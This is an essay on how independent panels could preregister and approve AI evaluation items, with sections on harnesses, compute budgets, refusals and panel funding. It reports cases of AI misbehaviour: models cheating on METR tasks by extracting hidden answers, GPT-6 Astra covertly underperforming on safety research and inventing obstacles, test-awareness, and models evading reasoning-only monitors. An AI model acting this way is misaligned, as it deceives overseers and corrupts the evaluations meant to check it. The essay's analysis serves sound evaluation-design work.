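Clinical trials have rules for changing a plan after approval. In the United States, a sponsor testing an experimental drug must normally submit a protocol change to the FDA and get an ethics board's approval before making it. If patients are in immediate danger, the sponsor can make the change first and report it afterwards. Under international statistical guidance, sponsors should finalise the analysis plan before they learn which patients received which treatment.

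A panel could adapt these rules as follows:

1. Anyone who suspects a fault sends the panel the item number and the reason, but no scores.
2. Reviewers who have not seen any model's results decide whether the item is faulty, and whether to repair or drop it.
3. The panel publishes a notice of the change and a hash of the new file. The notice says who had seen results by then.
4. The evaluator applies the change to every model.
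5. The evaluator publishes the scores from before and after the change.

The evaluator would also need an emergency power to stop an item immediately, for example if a hacking task turned out to give models access to a real company's network.

A full rerun, which Cruz and Aji propose, is not always necessary. If the scoring rule was the only error, the evaluator can usually save money by marking the stored answers again. If the instructions were wrong, the models have to attempt the item again. They should not repeat the sound items, because that would give them a second chance to score well by luck. If an older model is no longer available, the fairest solution is to drop the item from every model's score.

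Even a complete rerun cannot correct for bias in which faults get reported. Suppose two equally good models take a 500-item test with 40 faulty items. Twenty of the faults cause only the first model to be marked wrong, and the other 20 affect only the second. If the first model's developer reports the 20 that affect its model and nobody looks for the rest, the first model will lead by 4 percentage points after the rerun. The panel should therefore check items itself, including ones that models passed, because people tend to investigate failures and miss faults that make a test too easy. On a dangerous-capability evaluation, a developer benefits from a lower score, so it will look hardest at the items its model solved.

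### Whether approval is too slow

Critics can object that AI tests stop being useful before a careful panel could approve them. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) says the life cycle of benchmarks has shrunk from years to months, and considers a benchmark already obsolete if the top model scores 80% on it when it launches.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, meaning the scores of the top five models were too close to separate reliably. Saturation was more common among older benchmarks. Keeping the test data private made little difference, but only four of the 60 had private test data, too few to support a firm conclusion.

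The figure of nearly half depends on a debatable choice. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues calculated uncertainty as if each test had only the square root of its actual number of items. A 500-item test therefore counts as about 22 items. If the best model scores 92% on it and the fifth-best 88%, its saturation index is 0.82 out of 1, which counts as high. With all 500 items, the index would be 0.01. When the researchers used the actual item counts, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed little.

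Even so, the delay is a serious problem. On SWE-bench Pro, the leading models' pass rate rose by about 7 percentage points a month for eight months. If a panel had spent the first four months approving the tasks, the pass rate would have been about 52% when testing began, and the test would have lost half its useful life.

One response is to start with harder items. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* recommends that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% at launch. At the same rate of progress, a test that started at 5% would take more than ten months to reach 80%, so a four-month review would still leave over six months to use it. Harder items work for comparing models, but not for dangerous-capability evaluations, where low scores on very hard items give false reassurance.

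A panel could avoid holding up releases for review by building a bank of approved items before any particular model needs them. Reviewers would add items throughout the year. Once a developer had frozen its model, the panel would draw a test from the bank by public lottery, so nobody could choose items to suit the model. With 2,000 items in the bank and 200 in each test, two tests would share only about 20 items on average. The bank would need items at many levels of difficulty so that the panel could keep drawing useful tests as models improved.

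Testing time depends on the type of item. At eight hours of expert testing per item, a bank of 2,000 would take 16,000 hours, or about nine years of one person's working time. A well-funded panel could manage that, but long tasks in realistic computer systems could take far longer to test. For those, the panel might keep a smaller bank and use each task only a few times.

Dangerous-capability evaluations can stay useful after models start to score highly. If a score of 50% or more calls for safeguards, a test on which every leading model scores 90% still shows that they all need safeguards, even though it can no longer rank them. The panel would need new items mainly when a new threat appeared. It could then approve a few quickly, label their results as provisional, and report those results separately until a full review was complete.

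## What developers and models can still influence once the items are fixed

After a panel has approved the items, a developer can still change the scores through the harness, the computing budget, the scoring rules, the model version and the treatment of refusals. Models can also influence their own scores. Some recognise when they are being tested, and at least one has covertly underperformed.

### The harness

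ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games without instructions. Players must discover the rules and the goal by making moves, and they score higher the fewer moves they need compared with people who played the same games. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize, which runs the test.

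The harnesses differ mainly in what the model retains between moves. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also keeps the model's private reasoning and summarises long games to fit its context window.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how two harness settings affected the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much.

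OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found a large effect too. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
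| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning effort setting changed the score by up to 45 points in the standard harness but hardly mattered in the adapted one. In the standard harness, the model also did better with no reasoning than with a little. Some of this may be luck, because ARC Prize reports a single run rather than an average of several.

The choice of harness can change which company's model scores highest. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard harness, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. But ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Fable at 97.72%, presumably from the adapted harness, and GPT-6.2 at 100%. If a panel had approved every game but left the choice of harness open, each company could have published a comparison in which its own model won.

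A harness can also contain its builder's solution to the task. The Decoder describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-built harness, scored 97.1% on a familiar game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. General features such as better memory should help with games that nobody has prepared for, but a hand-written strategy usually won't. A panel that lets developers supply their own harnesses should therefore collect them before it draws the items.

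### The computing budget

In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, allowing ten times as many tokens raised scores by up to 59%. A developer that wanted a low score could have stopped at the smaller token budget. If a panel approved several budgets and required a score at each, readers could see whether the scores had levelled off. When they haven't, OpenAI recommends calling the result a lower bound.

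OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost per success. Suppose an attempt at a hacking task costs $200 and works 5% of the time. A success then costs $4,000 on average, which many criminals could afford, even though a score of 5% looks reassuring. This calculation is more useful for tasks where an attacker can quickly tell whether an attempt has worked than for laboratory work, where a failed attempt may waste weeks.

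A written budget limits the evaluator only if someone enforces it. ARC Prize's testing policy caps each run at $10,000 and lists no exceptions, yet all 12 GPT-6 Astra runs in the table above cost between $17,332 and $49,791. There may be a good reason, but a panel that raises its limit for one model changes the test, so it should record an amendment and offer the same budget to the other models.

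### Scoring runs in which the model cheated

METR expresses a model's ability as a "time horizon", which is how long a human expert takes on tasks where the model is expected to succeed half the time. Excluding cheating cut GPT-5.4's time horizon from about 13 hours to 6.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways.

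| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it did not regard any of these estimates as robust. METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

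Choosing the rule for scoring cheating in advance would prevent a developer from picking the estimate it preferred, but the estimate could still be inaccurate. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting cheating as failure, as METR does, can understate what the model can do. On a dangerous-capability evaluation, that error favours the developer. The panel could use METR's rule for the main result and also require a second score that counts cheating as success.

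After the runs, someone must still decide which ones involved cheating. METR uses AI models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and several people then check them. An approval panel could ask for reviewers who do not know which company made the model. It should also check its own instructions for ambiguity, since METR believes a task's wording can affect how often models cheat.

### The version of the model

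Committing to one version of a model prevents a developer from entering many and keeping the best, but the commitment must also cover the settings. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes changes OpenAI made to its launch post for GPT-6 Astra after publishing it. One change raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ExploitBench, a hacking test, from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher score came from a level of reasoning effort that customers could not buy, and OpenAI said it was looking into restoring the old score.

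Four other figures changed. GPT-6 Astra's reported rate of hallucination (stating false information as fact) went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI said that most scores vary by a few percentage points between saved versions, harnesses and runs. Two of Anthropic's scores on a health benchmark also went up, so the changes do not prove that OpenAI was choosing flattering figures. Registering the model version, effort setting and number of runs beforehand would have made it clear which figures to publish.

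Safeguards can hide what a model can do, so a dangerous-capability evaluation should also test a version without them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR both the final version and a "railfree" one, presumably without the usual restrictions. The panel should name both versions in its plan.

### How refusals count

Suppose a model takes 100 items on biological weapons, refuses 30 and solves 42 of the other 70. Its score is 42% if refusals count as failures, 60% if the evaluator leaves them out, and 72% if they count as successes. If the alarm line were 50%, whether the developer had to act would depend on how the evaluator treated refusals.

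OpenAI asks evaluators to report how many samples refusals affected, but does not measure how much the refusals change scores. METR's guidelines for drawing out a model's abilities treat ethical refusals as "spurious" failures, because a small amount of extra training would probably remove them. An evaluator can fix the problem and rerun the item, or count the item as a success. METR described these guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

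Leaving out the refused items assumes that the model would have solved them at the same rate as the others. That assumption could be badly wrong if the model refuses mainly the most dangerous items. It is better to test a version that does not refuse, if the developer can provide one. But if the evaluation is meant to show how well the safeguards work, a refusal is the result the developer hopes for. The panel therefore has to decide what the score should measure before it can write the rule for scoring refusals.

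### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises, or appears to recognise, that it is being tested. It may then behave differently from how it would in ordinary use, for example by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, checked GPT-5.5 for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). According to OpenAI, Apollo led the model to understand that high scores might cause the company to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on another task, but in 52% of these samples its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test (a check on its behaviour and aims). None of the comparison samples showed such signs.

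The correct answers are good evidence that GPT-5.5 did not underperform on this test. They are weaker evidence about what it would do elsewhere, because a model that suspects its honesty is being tested has a reason to be honest. Suspecting a test does not prove bad intentions either, since students also usually try harder when they know they are taking an exam.

Apollo could find these signs only because it had the model's written reasoning, which may become less informative. According to OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform* (ptd, 2026), the model can do harder tasks without visible reasoning than earlier models could. In some sabotage tests, Astra and its sister model Sol also evaded more often than earlier models when monitors read only their reasoning. They rarely evaded monitors that saw everything they did.

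### A case of covert underperformance

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere had been looking for signs that models might sabotage safety research. Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that checking for this had seemed rather paranoid.

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports finding this behavior in GPT-6 Astra. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research on making models more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

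The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. But the model did not say it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

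Dangerous-capability evaluations might raise similar doubts, since they require models to plan attacks or work with pathogens, but OpenAI's experiment did not test this. If the same proportional loss occurred in these evaluations, a model able to solve 60% of the items would score about 38% (60 × 10/16) and would not trigger an alarm set at 50%.

Approving items cannot reveal whether a model will hold back, because the panel checks the instructions, answers and scoring before the model has attempted anything. After testing, a wrong answer from a model that held back can look the same as one from a model that could not do the task.

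OpenAI found the gap by presenting matched tasks in two ways, and a panel could approve such pairs. If the two versions used different tasks, the panel would need about 490 items in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 16%. It would need fewer if the model attempted the same tasks in both versions. However, the comparison would not show that the model was holding back if it did so equally in both.

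Adding more items may not help much either. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* considers a model that adopts a single strategy once it infers it is being tested. All its answers then depend on that strategy, so even thousands of them may reveal little about how it would behave when it thinks it isn't being tested.

### Fixing the harness or continuing to explore

A fair comparison between models needs rules that nobody can adjust after seeing the scores. This conflicts with finding the limit of what a model can do, because testers then have to notice what is holding the model back and try something else.

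ARC Prize and OpenAI disagreed in July 2026 about the harness used to test models. In a reply quoted by The Decoder, ARC Prize defended a standard approach without company-specific settings as the way to keep comparisons fair. OpenAI argued that the harness left out features its models rely on in ordinary use. A shared harness removes one way of favouring a company, but it can still suit some models better than others, as the reversed order of Fable and Astra suggests.

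OpenAI's playbook recommends different harnesses for different claims. For comparisons, evaluators should use a shared harness or a fixed set of standard ones chosen beforehand. For claims about what a model can do at its best, they should use the strongest setup a capable user could plausibly put together. For claims about safeguards, the harness should match the skill and resources of the expected attacker. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse, its experts strengthened their attack with a custom harness that a panel could hardly have specified months earlier.

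*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* illustrates how much this freedom can matter. Suppose an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000 test prompts and an acceptable one to 1 in 2,000. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 fixed prompts, the odds that it is the unsafe one fall by only 23%. Now suppose skilled testers who adapt their approach would break the unsafe model 90% of the time and the acceptable one 10% of the time. If they fail once, the odds fall to a ninth of what they were. Lowering the odds that much with fixed prompts would take about 4,400 of them, all without a harmful answer.

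These rates are invented for illustration, and the advantage depends on the gap between them. Testers who would break both models 90% of the time learn nothing about which one they have. Outsiders also can't easily tell how likely a team was to succeed, so "we tried hard and found nothing" may mean very little.

Improving the harness over time makes new scores hard to compare with old ones, just as replacing items does. When METR (2026) changed its tasks and testing software at the same time, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. These figures do not show the effect of the software alone.

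### A fixed core with separate open-ended testing

An evaluation could have two parts. The panel would approve a fixed core of tasks, and a separate team would then look for ways to get better performance from the model.

| | Fixed core | Open-ended testing |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Approved and sealed | Separate items, which testers can add to |
| Harness | One shared harness and one from the developer, both frozen beforehand | Anything a capable user or attacker might build |
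| Budget | Several levels, set in advance | A minimum amount of effort, with no fixed method |
| Report | Every score | The strongest result and a log of all attempts |
| Main use | Comparing models and tracking progress | Finding abilities that the core missed |

The developer or evaluator would adjust its harness on practice items before the core began. METR similarly sets up each model on a small practice set, then launches six runs of every task in a larger test set. Its guidelines allow evaluators to fix spurious failures during the final test. In the core, the panel should permit this only for faults it listed in advance, such as crashes. Someone outside the developer should read the records of the failed runs.

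On a dangerous-capability evaluation, the rules should allow results from the open-ended part to raise the estimate of danger but not lower it. If the alarm threshold were 50% and a model scored 20% on the core, but testers later found a setup that reached 65%, the developer would have to treat the model as having passed the threshold. The same would apply if the model scored 55% on the core and the testers managed only 40%. METR's guidelines apply a similar principle to repeated runs. If leaving out or redoing runs significantly lowers the score, METR treats that as evidence of gaming.

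Testers who try many setups will sometimes get a high score by luck, as will developers who test many variants. Testers should repeat the best setup on unused items before relying on its exact score, especially when that score is near the alarm line. With 500 items, the best of ten equally good setups would score only about 3 points too high, which is small compared with the harness effects on ARC-AGI-3.

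ARC Prize reports results from two harnesses, which is the closest working example among these cases, although both harnesses are fixed and neither involves an open-ended search. Separate reporting has not stopped people from mixing the results. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, featured the 99.9% score. TNW acknowledges that its coverage compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness, which is still a large improvement. ARC Prize's results table now gives one figure per model with no harness label, despite its policy of labelling them.

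A panel should therefore say beforehand which figure is the main result for each purpose. This would be the core score in the shared harness for comparisons between companies, and the highest credible score from either part for decisions about danger. The panel could also require companies to name the harness whenever they quote a score.

The greater weakness is that the open-ended part depends on how hard the testers try. A developer that ran it alone could make a weak attempt and report that it had found nothing. A minimum budget and a complete log would help, but neither measures skill. The developer should not choose the testers, and a second team should occasionally try to beat their results. METR's guidelines recommend using a second team to check whether the first missed an easy improvement.

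This design would improve the chance of catching a model that holds back, because testers could read its reasoning, vary the tasks and follow up suspicious failures, but it would not remove the problem. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI's checks would also catch something worse. If later models appeared much better behaved, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. It says that ruling this out requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which traditional pre-release testing does not provide.

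## Who sits on the panel, who appoints it and who pays

A panel that depends on AI developers for money or future work has a reason to approve the tests those developers want. The best experimental evidence on removing such dependence comes from pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the most polluting kinds of factory in Gujarat have had to send the state's environmental regulator a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The rules included safeguards, such as barring an audit firm from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row and letting the regulator strike off firms that filed false reports. But factories typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors were apparently skipping some measurements.

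Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator at 473 factories. They chose about half of the factories at random and changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
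3. Staff from engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the rechecks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

Near the end, the researchers also rechecked factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the rechecks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. Such false readings were about 80% less common under the new system. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better firms joining it. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of auditors' particle readings fell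 just below the limit, compared with 14% of the rechecks.

The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Honest reports seem to have mattered most where the regulator was likely to act on them. A panel's tests may likewise have little effect on developers unless a bad score has consequences.

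The experiment had too few factories to test each of the four changes separately, so it cannot show which of them caused the improvement. Duflo and colleagues argue that some would have failed alone. Auditors could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing readings if nobody rechecked their work, and a reputation for leniency would still have won them clients without random assignment. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence for the bonus, but the researchers did not randomise that change. The results therefore offer little support for an AI panel that copied only the central fund.

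Pollution auditing also differs from approving test items. A second pollution reading can show that the first was wrong, but a panel's choice can't be checked this way because there is no single correct set of items. The experiment applies more closely to the evaluator who runs the tests. A second group could still recheck a random fifth of the candidate items without seeing the panel's decisions. The organisers could also secretly add items with known faults and count how many the panel caught.

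### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark on which OpenAI's o3 model scored 25%, shows how a developer can have privileged access to a test that outside experts wrote. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, a statement from January 2025, sets out the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and owned them. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for 50 that Epoch was still finalising, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

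Epoch also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It asked before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December. In a new version of its paper, Epoch then thanked OpenAI for its support but did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them. Epoch explained this the next month, after the online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew attention to the arrangement.

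Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was involved. Replying to the post, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access. Epoch's statement adds that Epoch could have told contributors the sponsor was an AI company. Both accounts can be true if the contract barred Epoch only from naming the company and disclosing its access. Besiroglu said that Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians about the funding, without naming the company, and called this inconsistency a mistake.

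Besiroglu also described a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems. Other people in the discussion pointed out that a company could benefit without training on them, by scoring successive versions of a model and keeping the changes that helped. These accounts contain no evidence that OpenAI did either. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But he said in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* that Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the hidden set.

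Epoch AI's later *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that, on the benchmark's hardest problems, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 that OpenAI had access to (18%) and 10 of the 20 that Epoch had held back (50%). This is somewhat reassuring, because if access had inflated the score, the model should have done better on the problems OpenAI had access to. However, the two groups may differ in difficulty, and the result is for a different model from o3.

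Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and access before they took part, and it now discloses OpenAI's role on the benchmark's web page. That page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, also reports that in June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 because of errors. These made up 42% of the problems, and expert mathematicians had vetted them. Even complete independence from OpenAI would not have prevented the errors, and few outsiders could have found them because nearly all of the faulty problems were secret.

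Epoch AI's newer benchmark of unsolved problems has something closer to an approval panel. According to Epoch's *About FrontierMath*, mathematicians propose problems and a board of three other mathematicians decides which are important enough to include. Epoch is the benchmark's sole owner. *FrontierMath*, Epoch's announcement of the pilot version, credits a grant from Schmidt Sciences and calls the benchmark "essentially a preregistration" of how interesting the problems are.

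Epoch still earns money from OpenAI, a company whose models it tests. It sells access to the programs that check solutions and has promised every buyer the same terms, but as of July 2026 OpenAI was the only buyer. Buyers must tell Epoch about any successful solution, but Epoch mentions no such duty for failed attempts. A company could therefore try all the problems and report only the ones it solved, although Epoch also runs its own tests of leading models.

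### The US testing centre and the White House

A government can pay for a panel without money from developers, but officials may have their own reasons to prefer certain results, such as helping the country's leading companies or avoiding bad news about a policy.

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) assesses new AI models for the US Commerce Department. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cited two anonymous former officials who said officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the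 director of its science and technology office and to the National Cyber Director.

Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that a closer relationship with the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Neither report describes the White House changing a test or a result.

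The centre was already in a weak position. The government hired a director in April and fired them within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on AI models, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Outsiders cannot tell whether it stopped because of political pressure, staff departures or something else. If a panel's results could go unpublished in the same way, settling the tests in advance would do little to prevent selective reporting.

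A government can fund a panel without this much political control. The US government also pays for the NAEP school tests, but the law protects the independence of the board that approves the questions. A government-funded AI panel would need similar protection, including fixed terms for its members and a legal duty to publish.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

In September 2026, more than 100 people signed an open letter about embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside AI companies with access to internal systems. Signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter sets out five conditions:

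1. Evaluators control what they write and disclose conflicts of interest. No leading AI company owns or governs them or gives them other significant business, and their pay does not depend on what they find.
2. Each company works with several evaluation organisations and lets them say publicly where they disagree.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies can remove sensitive details, but only through a process with a time limit.
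4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators' funding is secure enough to survive them.
5. Evaluators get the same access as a company's most trusted employees, except to some data about customers and other outsiders.

The first four conditions would also suit an approval panel, but they don't cover who chooses the evaluators. Gujarat's auditors worked for separate firms, and many still filed false reports because a factory could hire someone else the next year. A flat fee doesn't remove that pressure. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The fourth condition would help if someone other than the company under test provided the money.

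The fifth condition would harm an approval panel. Someone who can see a developer's internal systems can see how its unreleased model performs, and could then choose items that suit that model. The panel and the embedded evaluators should therefore be different people. The LLM Olympiad proposal similarly separates those who choose the tasks from those who run the models.

### Finding experts without ties to developers

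It is unclear how many qualified people could meet the first condition, and demand for them is growing. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Many people gain experience of testing AI by working with the companies that make it. The letter's signatories include a staff member at METR, which has tested models in cooperation with developers.

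Suppose there are 60 suitable experts and five developers, and each developer has ties to a random fifth of the experts. On average, about 20 experts would have no ties to any developer (60 × 0.8⁵), but 48 would have no ties to a given developer. This is one reason to exclude experts only from decisions about developers they have ties to, rather than from the whole panel.

A court can deal with conflicts of interest case by case, but a panel usually approves the same items for every company. An expert with ties to one developer could help it by approving items on which a rival does badly, so when an evaluation compares companies, a tie to any of them is a conflict. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, an expert with ties to a rival might favor items that make the model look more dangerous, in order to delay its release.

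A better solution is to separate advice from voting. Experts with ties could write items, solve them and point out faults, but only people without ties would vote on approval. NAEP does something similar, since most of its board members are not testing experts and specialists outside the board write the questions. The voters would still need to know enough to notice when an adviser was steering them, so they should hear from advisers with ties to different companies.

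### Four ways to appoint and pay a panel

Who appoints the panel and who pays for it are separate choices. A government could appoint a panel that developers pay for, and if many companies pay into a shared fund, someone still has to choose the panel's members.

| Design | Who could bias the items | How the bias might show |
|---|---|---|
| Developers appoint and pay | The developer, by rehiring panels that suit it | Approved items favour its older models, or danger tests miss abilities that others find |
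| Government appoints and pays | Officials or politicians | They replace members suddenly, drop topics or delay reports |
| A pooled fund pays and its managers appoint | The largest contributors or the managers | The panel avoids topics that contributors dislike, or lacks money for costly tests |
| Members are drawn by lot from a roster | Whoever compiles the roster | The roster lacks certain views or specialities |

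Although letting the developer appoint the panel is the easiest option to arrange, it is the hardest to defend. The Gujarat results suggest that professional rules and the threat of losing a licence are not enough to keep auditors honest when the audited company can choose a more lenient one. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired its own auditor, so an AI panel that the developer did not hire would be unusual.

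A pooled fund removes the direct link between a company's payment and its result. Each developer could pay a share based on its revenue, fixed for several years, with no right to withdraw after a bad score. The Gujarat experiment did not test this kind of funding, because the researchers filled their pool with money raised for the study rather than a charge on the factories. If one developer provided most of an AI fund, the panel might still worry about offending it. Grants from foundations or governments would reduce that risk, although those funders may have their own views about AI.

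Drawing members by lot makes the panel harder to pack, provided the roster is fair. Suppose a panel of nine is drawn from a roster of 60. If 12 people on the roster favour a certain company, they have about a 1% chance of forming a majority of the panel. If 24 do, the chance is 25%. Several bodies should therefore nominate people for the roster, and the organisers should publish the names before the draw. A random panel may also lack an essential specialist, so it is better to draw separately within each field.

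The most promising design seems to combine nominations from several bodies, selection by lot, pooled funding and a second group that rechecks some decisions. This is closest to what worked in Gujarat, but nobody in these accounts has tried it on AI evaluations.

Under any of these designs, an outside team could check for bias after the panel votes by running older models from several companies on both the approved and the rejected items. Suppose there are 200 items in each group, and one company's model solves 60% of the approved items and 45% of the rejected ones, while its rivals' models solve 50% of each. That pattern would be unlikely to arise by chance. It might have a cause other than bias, such as a topic on which that company's models are strong, but the panel should have to explain it.

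### Rules for panel members

Members should declare any jobs, consulting work, grants and shares that connect them or their close family to an AI developer. Anyone with a current tie to a company whose model will be compared should sit out the whole round of approvals. Members should not vote on items they wrote or items for which they have seen results from a model under test. The panel should publish each recusal, because a member who keeps withdrawing may be unsuitable.

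Leaks are easier to limit if no member sees every item. If three of the nine members review each of 500 items, each member sees about 167. A developer that obtained and memorised one member's share could raise a model's score from 60% to about 73%, compared with 100% if it had the full set. The organisers could also give each member a slightly different wording, so that they could trace a leaked item to its source. After a leak, they should announce it, replace every item that may have been exposed and remove the member responsible. Developers should have to report any approved items they receive.

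A member who disagrees with the majority needs protection as well as a published vote. Members should serve fixed terms, and whoever appoints them should be able to dismiss them only for listed reasons, such as leaking items or hiding a conflict of interest. If dissenters keep losing their seats, outsiders will have reason to suspect that members are being pressured to agree. Members should also be free to publish a dissent without the panel's approval, as long as it doesn't reveal secret items.

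Panel members should not work for a tested company while they serve or for some time afterwards. The hope of a well-paid job could influence a member, as the hope of repeat business influenced Gujarat's auditors. Former members also know the secret items. The ban could last until the panel has retired every item the member saw, with a minimum of perhaps a year. It would put off some good candidates, particularly those early in their careers, so the fund should pay members well and compensate them for the waiting period.

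## How far existing outside evaluations of AI fix tests in advance

Outside organisations already test many leading AI models, but none of the arrangements described here gives outsiders binding approval of the test items before testing begins. Most evaluators choose their own tests, and some publish the questions they want to answer weeks before they start. Evaluators can still change the tests as they learn about a model, and the company that made the model usually decides what to do about the results.

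### Who controls the tests and the results

The table covers the main arrangements. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are independent research organisations. The EU code of practice is a set of voluntary rules that companies can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. "Tests" here includes open-ended investigations, because some evaluators search a company's records instead of running a set of test items.

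| Arrangement | Who picks the tests | When the tests become final | Who sees results first | Who can limit publication | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | METR, using data that Anthropic shared | No fixed set of items | METR and Anthropic | Anthropic, by redacting non-public information | Anthropic decides |
| METR at OpenAI | METR, within one agreed training run | During the work | METR | Unclear | OpenAI decides |
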